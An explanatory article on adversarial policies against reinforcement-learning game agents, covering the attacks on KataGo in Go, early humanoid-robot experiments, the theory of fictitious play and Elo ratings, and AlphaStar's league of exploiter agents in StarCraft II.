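# Adversarial policies against game-playing AI in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Go

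## What is an adversarial policy, and how do programs learn competitive games?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that a program learns in order to beat one particular opponent, and it does not have to be good play in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a Go program that loses to human amateurs but almost always beats a program far stronger than any human.

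The idea of an adversarial policy comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Between 2016 and 2019, programs trained this way beat top professionals at the board game Go and at two video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. They learned largely by playing against versions of themselves. Adversarial policies are a way to find the weaknesses that remain after this kind of training.

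### Learning by playing

The program that plays the game is called the agent. At each step it receives an observation, such as the board or the positions of nearby units, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network that usually outputs a probability for each possible action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities.

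A game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains, the other loses. The reward is then easy to define, with a positive number for a win and a negative one for a loss, but learning is slow at first because a beginner almost never wins. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* with simulated humanoid robots, which cannot score a penalty by luck if they cannot yet walk. The researchers gave the robots small rewards for actions such as standing up and moving forward, and reduced these to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, after which only the result of the contest counted.

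The opponents come from self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. This keeps the opposition at about the right strength, since it gets harder as the agent gets better. When Bansal and colleagues matched agents only against the newest version of their opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing the opponent at random from older versions gave steadier training and more robust agents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's agent played its latest self in 80% of games and older selves in the other 20%.

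Many agents also have a value network, which estimates the agent's chance of winning from a given situation. Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents use this estimate only during training, while Go programs also use it during games to evaluate possible future positions as they look ahead.

### Tree search and visits

A strong Go program chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move its policy network rates highest. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position, follows moves already in the tree, and adds one new position at the end, which the value network evaluates. The program then adds that evaluation to the average for every move along the path. Each pass is called a visit (or playout), and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much the program searches.

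At each fork the search follows the move with the highest score, where the score is roughly

average value + (policy probability × √total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move).

The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

Suppose there are only two moves, A and B (the numbers are made up). The policy network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. After one visit each, the value network estimates the chance of winning at 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B. The scores are about 1.10 and 0.76, so the next visit goes to A. The search looks one move deeper, finds a strong reply for the opponent, and gets a value of 0.10. A's average drops to 0.35. The scores are now about 0.75 for A and 0.81 for B, so the search switches to B. If further visits pull A's average down to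 about 0.15 and leave B's near 0.55, then out of a hundred visits, roughly 15 go to A and 85 to B. The program plays B, even though its policy network gave A a higher probability.

So search can correct an initial error, but only if it reaches the end of the game or a position that the value network evaluates correctly.

Programs of this type also use search in training. Wang and colleagues describe how this works in KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program at the time of their work. The policy network learns to imitate the moves that search selects, and the value network learns to predict who won the self-play game. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate.

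### Three games

The three games make very different demands. The StarCraft II details come from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the agent of that name, and from the full account that followed, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. The Dota 2 details and the length of a Go game come from Berner and colleagues.

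| | StarCraft II | Dota 2 | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One against one | Five against five | One against one |
| Hidden information | Yes, players must scout | Yes, a team sees only the area near its own units and buildings | None |
| Pace | Real time | Real time | Alternating turns |
| Length of a game | About 10 minutes, at most about an hour | About 45 minutes, some 20,000 decisions | About 150 moves |
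| Search during play | No, actions come straight from the network | No, actions come straight from the network | Yes |

Go is the cleanest test of the three. Both players see the whole board, physical speed doesn't matter, and a lack of time to look ahead can't explain a program's blunders. It is also the only game here whose rules readers need to know to follow the attacks.

### The Go rules that matter here

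In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19×19 grid, with Black first. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A large capture usually decides the game.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone placed in one would have no liberties while the other stayed open. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go lies in telling which groups are alive and which are dead many moves before any capture.

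In some Go positions, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding a move that recreates the position from just before the opponent's last move, so a player who wants to recapture must first play elsewhere. The broader superko rule forbids recreating any earlier position in the game. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, describe two forms: positional superko, which is based only on the stones on the board, and situational superko, which also depends on whose turn it is.

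A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. *The game of Go* gives rules that John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote to be precise enough for a computer. Under these rules, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones surround. White usually gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. In a game between unequal players, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones, which amount to several free moves before White's first.

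Human Go players rarely play on until every dead stone is gone. They stop, agree which stones are dead, and remove them before counting. Programs in a computer match don't make such an agreement. In the games that Wang and colleagues ran, the software scored the board automatically after removing only the enemy stones inside groups that an algorithm could prove uncapturable. Dead stones anywhere else still counted, so a program that passed too early could lose a game that any human referee would have given it.

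### What the attacker may do

Research on fooling neural networks began with images. Pixel changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and researchers later found that the same method works on game-playing agents that take screen images as input. But the attacker must be able to alter the victim's input directly, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* that real attackers can seldom do that. For example, a pedestrian can step into the road but cannot add noise to a car's camera, and a trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot rewrite other people's orders.

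The attacker in this setup therefore has much less power. It controls an ordinary player, the adversary, and can affect what the victim observes only by making legal moves. The victim is a trained agent whose policy is fixed. This is realistic for many deployed systems, especially safety-critical ones, which developers normally test and then freeze. The setup excludes victims that keep learning from their defeats.

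Freezing the victim also makes the mathematics much easier. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state *s*, the adversary's action *a* and the victim's action *v*. Once the victim's policy is fixed, *v* is just a random draw whose odds depend on *s*. From the adversary's side the victim has become part of the environment, like gravity or friction, and the game has turned into a one-player problem: find the policy with the highest expected value of

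r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, set to 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. Any standard reinforcement-learning method can work on that. An attacker who solved it perfectly would have the best response to the victim, and whatever a trained adversary manages in practice is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, meaning how much a perfect opponent could win from it.

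Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim. Gleave and colleagues assumed black-box access, meaning the attacker could play unlimited games against the victim but could not see its internal workings. The later attacks on Go programs assume gray-box access, which lets the attacker run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but not see the weights. An adversary that uses tree search needs gray-box access because it has to predict the victim's replies as it looks ahead. Anyone who can download a Go program has at least this much access.

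Even under these limits, an attacker could build a stronger Go player, by training it longer or letting it search deeper, and call the result an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore track how much computation is used as well as the win rate, and they look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that ordinary player beats the adversary. They also reject attacks that tamper with the board. Other researchers had made KataGo play badly, when it searched fewer than 50 visits, by adding two carefully chosen moves to the position. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can choose the victim's moves might as well make it resign, which seems right.

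### The first adversarial policies

The victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments were agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained and released. They controlled simulated bodies, mostly humanoid, in several contests. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo, each player tries to stay standing while the other falls. The victims had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% of that, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

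In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker from self-play won 47% of its matches, while the adversary won 86%. These figures are for the best of five training runs, over 1,000 matches. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The penalty-shootout adversary also stayed on the ground.

The adversary could not do that in sumo, where a player who falls loses, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches. Against two other victims, the same approach won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than ordinary opponents won, so the attack did not work well on every victim. It did much worse again when the sumo wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim observing fewer numbers about its opponent's joints, 15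 instead of 24. That may be right, but a four-legged body is also harder to knock over, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers blindfolded the victim, a runner, by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a constant, as if the blocker had never left its starting place. As expected, the runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, however, the blindfolded runner won 99% of the time. The adversary had been winning through its effect on what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

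The victims may have lost partly because the adversary looked strange to them. In Bansal and colleagues' original reward scheme, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was still standing and nothing if it was not, so the victims had probably seen few successful opponents lying down. But Gleave and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move its joints at all. Each won less than 1% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so strangeness alone was not enough in those games; the adversary had found particular poses that worked. The penalty shootout is weaker evidence, because the same two opponents won as often as 30 to 50% of the time there.

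The obvious remedy is to train the victim against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary forgot how to deal with a normal blocker. One trained against both did better, but it still lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48% before retraining. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they had to do it by lying where the runner would trip over them. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging because confusing the victim no longer worked.

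The humanoid experiments could not show whether stronger agents would also be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues describe the earlier victims as below human level, and note that in simulated robotics a small change in the victim's actions is often enough to lose the match. The victims may have lost only because they were undertrained, and an agent with far more training, playing a game where no one can fall over, might have no such weakness. Testing this required a clearly strong victim, which is why later work turned to KataGo.

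## Why does self-play not guarantee a player that cannot be exploited?

In theory, one kind of self-play produces a player that no opponent can exploit. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and a proof followed the same year. The self-play that trains real game programs resembles Brown's procedure but leaves out several things the proof needs.

### Measuring exploitability

A best response to a policy is whatever policy wins the most against it on average. The value of a game is the average payoff when both sides play perfectly, which is zero if the rules treat both players alike. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game this makes each equilibrium policy safe, because it earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that:

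exploitability = best response's expected payoff against the policy − value of the game

Both quantities are counted from the best response's side.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. At equilibrium, each player chooses each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. If a player instead chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, averaging 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round.

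The same calculation applies to Go if a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and the players alternate colours so that the value of the game is 0. The strongest adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Its average payoff was 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95 out of a possible 1, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least about 0.95.

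### What a failed attack proves

The figure of 0.95 is a lower bound, since the true best response may do better. Computing that response exactly means working through the whole game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that this is barely feasible for a simple two-player form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

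A trained attacker can underestimate how exploitable a policy is. Timbers and colleagues tested theirs on some very simple poker policies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a policy that called every bet, the attacker won only 69% of what was available. A strong ordinary opponent is a poor substitute for an attacker. In a small poker game, a near-equilibrium player won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak agent, because an equilibrium policy is designed to protect its own position rather than exploit the opponent's mistakes.

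A failed attack is weak evidence that a player cannot be exploited. Timbers and colleagues also attacked a chess program they had trained in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games. The attack worked on a version saved after 50,000 training steps but not on those saved after 100,000 or more. The later versions were still far from perfect, since even with search the program could not beat the conventional chess engine Stockfish above its fifth difficulty level. The researchers think the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

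KataGo's resistance to simple attacks did not show that it was robust. Wang and colleagues tried four scripted attacks on a version they had modified so that it could not pass too early: random moves near the edge, a spiral, random moves anywhere, and copying the opponent's moves in mirror image. None worked well, even when KataGo played without search. The trained adversary then beat the same version, also without search, in all 1,048 games.

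Exploitability can also fail to distinguish a strong Go program from a weak one. With a fractional komi there are no draws, so under perfect play one colour always wins. If a program always plays the same move in the same position and is not perfect, some sequence of moves beats it from a position it should have won, and a best response will play that sequence every time. Its exploitability is therefore 1, the same as that of a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues make this point about chess, and suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a way to win. This seems the more useful question for Go, because KataGo is likely to have some losing line, and it matters a great deal whether an attacker can find one with a reasonable amount of training.

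### What fictitious play guarantees

In Brown's procedure, called fictitious play, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move. In each round, both players treat those frequencies as the opponent's policy, choose the best response to it, and then update the counts. Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the players' average policies approach equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices, though they don't in some other games.

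The players' average strategies converge, but their moves may never settle down. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, describe repeated rock-paper-scissors in which both players repeat one move many times, then switch to the next. One cycle has runs of 35, 36 and 37 rounds, the next has 38, 39 and 40, and so on. Each move's share of the whole history approaches a third. But a player who copied only the latest move would be playing pure rock, paper or scissors, and would lose every round to an opponent who noticed.

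Convergence can also be extremely slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that exploitability shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so that four times as many rounds would halve it. Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten choices per player where it shrinks more slowly, even though the players never have to break a tie after the first round. Abernethy and colleagues then proved that there is no limit to how slow convergence can get. In one of their games, with 76 choices per player, halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to be difficult, so the results don't show how fast the procedure would converge in Go. But a proof of eventual convergence doesn't guarantee low exploitability within a fixed training budget.

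Researchers have since adapted the idea to games with many successive moves, under the name fictitious self-play. The usual ways of training game programs depart from the original in several respects:

| | Fictitious play | Self-play in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | The average of everything played so far | The latest copy, or a sample of recent and older copies |
| Reply | An exact best response | A small improvement found by trial and error |
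| Final player | The average over all rounds | Usually the latest network |
| Training time | Unlimited | Until the budget runs out |

Which of these matters most depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, and in video games with hidden information, a player may have to mix several plans unpredictably, so keeping only the latest policy can be a serious mistake. In Go, a perfect player could always choose a single best move, so the inexact replies are probably the bigger problem. Self-play corrects the mistakes that copies of the program exploit, but it may leave a mistake uncorrected if no copy ever plays the moves that lead to it.

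### How training can go round in circles

The simplest form of self-play trains each new copy to beat only the one before it. Starting with the rock-paper-scissors player from earlier, and assuming that each copy learns an exact best response, training goes like this:

1. The starting player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each.
2. The next copy learns to play paper every time.
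3. The copy after that learns to play scissors every time.
4. The next learns to play rock every time.
5. The next learns to play paper every time, and the cycle starts again.

Each new copy beats the one before it, so training appears to succeed constantly. Meanwhile, exploitability rises from 0.25 to 1, the worst possible value, and stays there however long training continues.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, identify the hidden assumption. Self-play of this kind assumes that a copy which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game, where each agent has a strength f and the result of A against B depends only on

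f(A) − f(B).

In a purely transitive game, where the agent with the higher skill rating f wins, training against the latest copy is a sensible way to increase f. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's average result against the whole set of agents is zero, so its wins are offset by losses to other agents. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

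Suppose, with invented numbers, that A beats B by 3 points on average, B beats C by 3, and A and C tie. Averaging each player's results, including a tie with itself, gives strengths of 1, 0 and −1. On strength alone, A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1, and A should beat C by 2. Subtracting these margins from the actual results leaves a cycle in which A gains 2 points against B, B gains 2 against C, and C gains 2 against A. The results therefore contain both a ranking from A to C and a cycle, and a training method that uses only results against the latest opponent cannot distinguish a gain in strength from a move around the cycle.

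Training against older copies of the agent as well as the current one, as OpenAI did for Dota 2, helps because a policy that only cycles through the same strategies will soon meet an earlier version that beats it. AlphaStar went further by training against a population of agents, some of them built to find weaknesses. But an old copy can only reveal a weakness that its own style of play exploits.

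### Do cycles disappear at high skill?

Before the attacks on KataGo, there was a reasonable argument that cycles would matter little for the best programs. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that the strategies in games people enjoy are arranged in the shape of a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents how many cycles exist at that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another, and narrow again near perfect play. If this is right, self-play may cycle between strategies early on, but a strong enough program should mostly get past the cycles.

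Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be very wide by showing that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next. In their proof, each player spends its opening moves on its own half of the board, placing stones in an order that encodes an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists a winner for each pair, and play to produce that result, resigning if necessary. The winners in the table can be chosen freely, so they can be chosen to form a huge cycle. Nobody would play like this, and the strategies are neither very strong nor very weak.

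The narrow upper part is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues support with experiments. For most games they built about 1,000 players from standard search algorithms, varying how far each one looked ahead and including some that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into layers. The top layer contains the players in a Nash equilibrium of the whole collection, and each lower layer is found the same way among the players that remain. A large layer means a lot of cycling at that level. The layers were largest at intermediate strength in games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go, though the Go board was only 3×3. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in human games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in more than 10,000 human games of Chinese chess.

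Wang and colleagues' strongest adversary beats KataGo but plays at novice level against other opponents. It earned a rank of about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Since KataGo easily beats novices, these results form a cycle that extends from near the top of human and computer play almost down to beginners.

In one sense, this is consistent with the spinning top hypothesis. A perfect Go player never loses a won game, so cycles must vanish at the highest level of skill, and KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its record against people suggests. Czarnecki and colleagues also warned that cycles might trouble learning algorithms more than they trouble humans, since an algorithm trained only to beat certain opponents may find a weak strategy that does so. But we can't conclude from the hypothesis that a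 superhuman program is safe from weak opponents.

The evidence for it also came from sampled programs and human players that were unlikely to reveal the problem, because they were mostly trying to play well, or in some cases to lose, and none had trained against one particular victim. Balduzzi and colleagues had pointed out that an agent that seems worse than all the others may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed. The adversary fits that description because it looks like an ordinary bad player against human opponents.

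### Why an Elo rating hides such cycles

Developers usually track a program's progress with Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. The predicted chance that A beats B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Only the difference in ratings matters, which makes this a transitive model. If A has a higher rating than B, and B a higher one than C, the formula has to favour A over C. No set of ratings can describe rock-paper-scissors.

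The Go results show how badly ratings can predict the outcome of a match. Suppose KataGo always beats an amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97.3% of the time. If all three play each other equally often, the best-fitting ratings lie within about 13 points of one another and give KataGo a 52% chance against the adversary, when the true figure is 2.7%. Adding thousands of ordinary players to the pool would separate the ratings but make this prediction worse. KataGo would be rated at the top and the adversary at novice level, so the rating formula would make KataGo a near-certain winner.

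Elo can mislead even without a cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. The first beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. Elo ranks the second player above the first, even though the first is favored against both opponents. Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that adding near-copies of an agent can distort them, so a pool full of copies of the adversary would lower KataGo's rating even if KataGo played no differently.

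Estimates of KataGo's strength also assume transitivity. Wang and colleagues, who state this assumption, put KataGo at about 4,500 points with 512 visits per move, on a scale where the best human had 3,845. They calculated this from a chain of matches between programs, starting from one that had beaten professionals. The estimate is still good evidence that KataGo would beat professionals who play in the normal way, but it doesn't measure how KataGo would do against an opponent trained only to beat it.

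## How did AlphaStar train against its own weaknesses in StarCraft II?

AlphaStar trained alongside exploiter agents, which were trained only to find ways to beat it. DeepMind regularly froze copies of these agents and added them to a pool of opponents called the league, and AlphaStar kept practising against them. This is close to attacking a program with adversarial policies while it is still learning and can correct its mistakes.

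### Why StarCraft II produces cycles

Each player in StarCraft II starts with a small base and a few workers that gather resources. Players use these resources to produce more workers, buildings or an army, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each of which has its own units and requires different strategies.

Much of the strategy is deciding when to stop building workers and start building soldiers. The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* gives a simplified example in which a worker and a soldier each cost 50 and a worker earns 40 a minute. A player who builds five workers instead of five soldiers earns an extra 200 a minute, enough to buy 20 soldiers after five minutes. But until then, the player has a smaller army and may not survive an attack.

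This makes an early rush, in which a player puts almost everything into a small army and attacks at once, a good plan against someone who has built only workers. The rush loses to an opponent who has built just enough defence to stop it, because the attacker has given up income for an army that achieved nothing. But that defender falls behind a player who builds only workers, so each plan beats one of the others and loses to the other. Players can't see which plan they are facing unless they send units to scout.

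DeepMind reports that agents in an early version of the league favoured quick rushes with Photon Cannons (gun emplacements) or Dark Templars (soldiers), but dropped these risky strategies as training went on.

DeepMind found that fictitious self-play, where an agent plays against a mixture of all its past versions, did not produce strong enough agents. One reason is that an agent can abandon a strategy before it has learned to use it well. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that already fights well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it flies them badly and loses more often, so training pushes it back towards ground units. Its copies then stop using aircraft too, and the agent gets no practice against an opponent who flies them well.

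### Starting from human games

DeepMind first addressed this problem by starting from human play. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%. They trained it further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players without any reinforcement learning.

The network also received a summary of the player's strategy in each game, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. During reinforcement learning, the researchers could give a main agent a summary from a human game and reward it for following that plan. They also penalised agents when their action probabilities differed greatly from the imitation network's. These two methods kept many human strategies in use in the league, including ones the agent might otherwise have abandoned after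 a few bad results.

Human data greatly improved the agents. In a smaller test setup, agents trained without it reached an Elo rating of 149. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, the penalty for drifting from that network raised it to 1,400, and the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540.

But the penalty may also have limited the exploiters. An exploiter that could win only by playing in a way no human does would be penalized the whole time it was learning to play that way. The humanoid adversaries described earlier won by lying on the ground, and a search that stays close to ordinary play could easily miss an attack like that.

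### The league

The league trained 12 agents at once for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each race, that would eventually play as AlphaStar. The other nine were exploiters. All 12 started from the imitation network, and by the end the league had created almost 900 frozen players. The rules below come from Vinyals and colleagues.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
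| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents in 35% of games, all frozen players in 50%, and in 15% past main exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat | Current main agents, with some games against older copies if they are losing too often | All frozen players |
| When a frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
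| Reset to the imitation network | Never | Each time a copy joins | 25% of the time when a copy joins |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games plays half of them against older and usually weaker copies of the main agents, so that it wins often enough to learn. After a copy of the exploiter joins the league, the exploiter restarts from the imitation network, which encourages it to find a different weakness.

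League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can counter. The main exploiters never target league exploiters, so these strategies can rely on tricks that would fail against a prepared opponent.

The main agents have to learn to beat all of this, and they keep what they have learned because they never reset. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* gives an example. StarCraft players often protect a base with a wall of buildings, leaving a gap for their own units. In a game that professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch showed the reporter, AlphaStar had blocked the gap with a single unit. Researcher Oriol Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning in general but especially to the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably have slipped through an open gap.

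A main exploiter is almost an adversary in the sense used here, except that its victims keep learning while it trains and its training time is short. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps a second, 4 billion steps take about a day or two of the 44 days of training. An attacker who trains against a finished agent can continue for as long as the budget allows.

League training is related to policy-space response oracles, a method that repeatedly adds approximate best responses to a population, but it specifies in more detail which opponents each new agent should learn to beat.

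### Choosing the next opponent

With hundreds of frozen players in the league, the main agents would waste most of their games if they chose opponents uniformly at random, since they already beat nearly all of them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to how often the agent beats them. The probability that agent A plays opponent B is

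f(chance that A beats B) ÷ sum of f(chance that A beats C) over every candidate C.

The function f turns a win rate into a weight. The usual choice is

f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

so opponents that A rarely beats get large weights and an opponent that A always beats gets none. A larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead. This is largest at a win rate of 50% and so favours evenly matched opponents.

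Suppose an agent beats three opponents in 90%, 60% and 20% of games. With p = 1, their weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.3, gives the probabilities in the third column.

| Agent's win rate | Uniform choice | (1 − x), p = 1 | (1 − x)², p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 8% | 1% | 18% |
| 60% | 33% | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| 20% | 33% | 62% | 79% | 33% |

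The difference is much greater in a large league. Suppose the agent trains against 900 frozen players and beats 899 of them in 95% of games, but beats the last one, a successful exploiter, in only 5%. If opponents were chosen uniformly, the agent would face the exploiter about once in 900 games. Learning to beat it as reliably as the rest would raise the agent's average win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so training would barely reward fixing the weakness. With p = 2, the agent would face the exploiter in about 29% of games.

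Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a shift from maximising the average result to maximising the worst one, which low exploitability also requires. But this worst result is measured only against opponents already in the league, so the formula can make an agent practise against an exploit only after that exploit has been found.

### What the ablations showed

Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what that part contributed. They used a single map, with Protoss playing Protoss and much less training than the full league received, and measured strength as an Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents.

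One set of experiments used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The researchers measured forgetting by recording an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| How opponents were chosen | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play against the latest version | 1,519 | 46% |
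| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an Elo rating only slightly below that of the best method, the half-and-half mixture. But an agent trained by plain self-play typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its own predecessors, while agents trained with the mixture forgot much less about how to beat earlier versions. This is the paper's clearest evidence that an agent can be strong on average without being robust.

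Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The second gain may be overstated because the test agents included 20 early league exploiters from the full league, and main agents that had trained with league exploiters may have been better prepared for that test.

The researchers also measured how exploitable each league was as a whole. They treated it as a team that can choose which member to send into each game, and calculated its expected win rate when both teams choose their mixtures as well as possible. A league of main agents alone scored 6%, one that also had main exploiters scored 35%, and one with league exploiters as well scored 62%. This is a large improvement for the team as a whole, but exploiters give it more kinds of player to choose from, so the score could rise even if the main agents were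 no harder to exploit. The score also doesn't measure how the league would do against an attacker trained afterwards.

The main agents in the full league seem to have largely avoided rock-paper-scissors cycles. In Protoss games, the researchers found about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone, since newer main agents consistently beat older ones. They counted only cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time.

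The main agents also improved against 17 strategies kept out of league training, such as an early attack with Photon Cannons or an early switch to aircraft. The researchers built these opponents around particular human plans, so the improvement shows better resistance to strategies people use, but it is weaker evidence about ones no person would try.

The main exploiters did worse and worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, which is plausible. But the exploiters' task was also getting harder because each one restarted from the same imitation network with the same time limit, while the main agents it had to beat had weeks more training. By the end of the 44 days, the exploiters may no longer have had a fair chance of succeeding.

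### Later leagues

*TStarBot-X* (2020) notes that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents, and argues that the computation would have been better used elsewhere. Its own league had one main agent and eight exploiters, and the exploiters continued training so that they stayed competitive. Over 57 days, the league played 25.7 million matches and produced 124 frozen main agents and 452 frozen exploiters.

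The change has a drawback, at least in principle. An exploiter that keeps training has time to learn how to beat a strong opponent, while one that restarts is more likely to find something new. AlphaStar's league exploiters were a compromise, since they restarted only a quarter of the time.

Exploiters also take a lot of computation to train, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and much of the later work tried to use them more efficiently. ROA-Star, by Huang and colleagues, gave exploiters explicit goals and trained agents to recognise what their opponent was doing. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) uses the same kind of league and aims to train exploiters with less data.

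*'AlphaStar' directory*, an online bibliography, lists 2023 work by other researchers on learning StarCraft II entirely from recorded matches and on having language models play it. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still uses AlphaStar's division into main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters to explain league training.

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

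AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, before the league took its final form. This version could play only Protoss against Protoss on one map. On 12 December it beat TLO, a professional who normally plays Zerg, 5–0. A week later, after more training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players according to DeepMind, by the same score.

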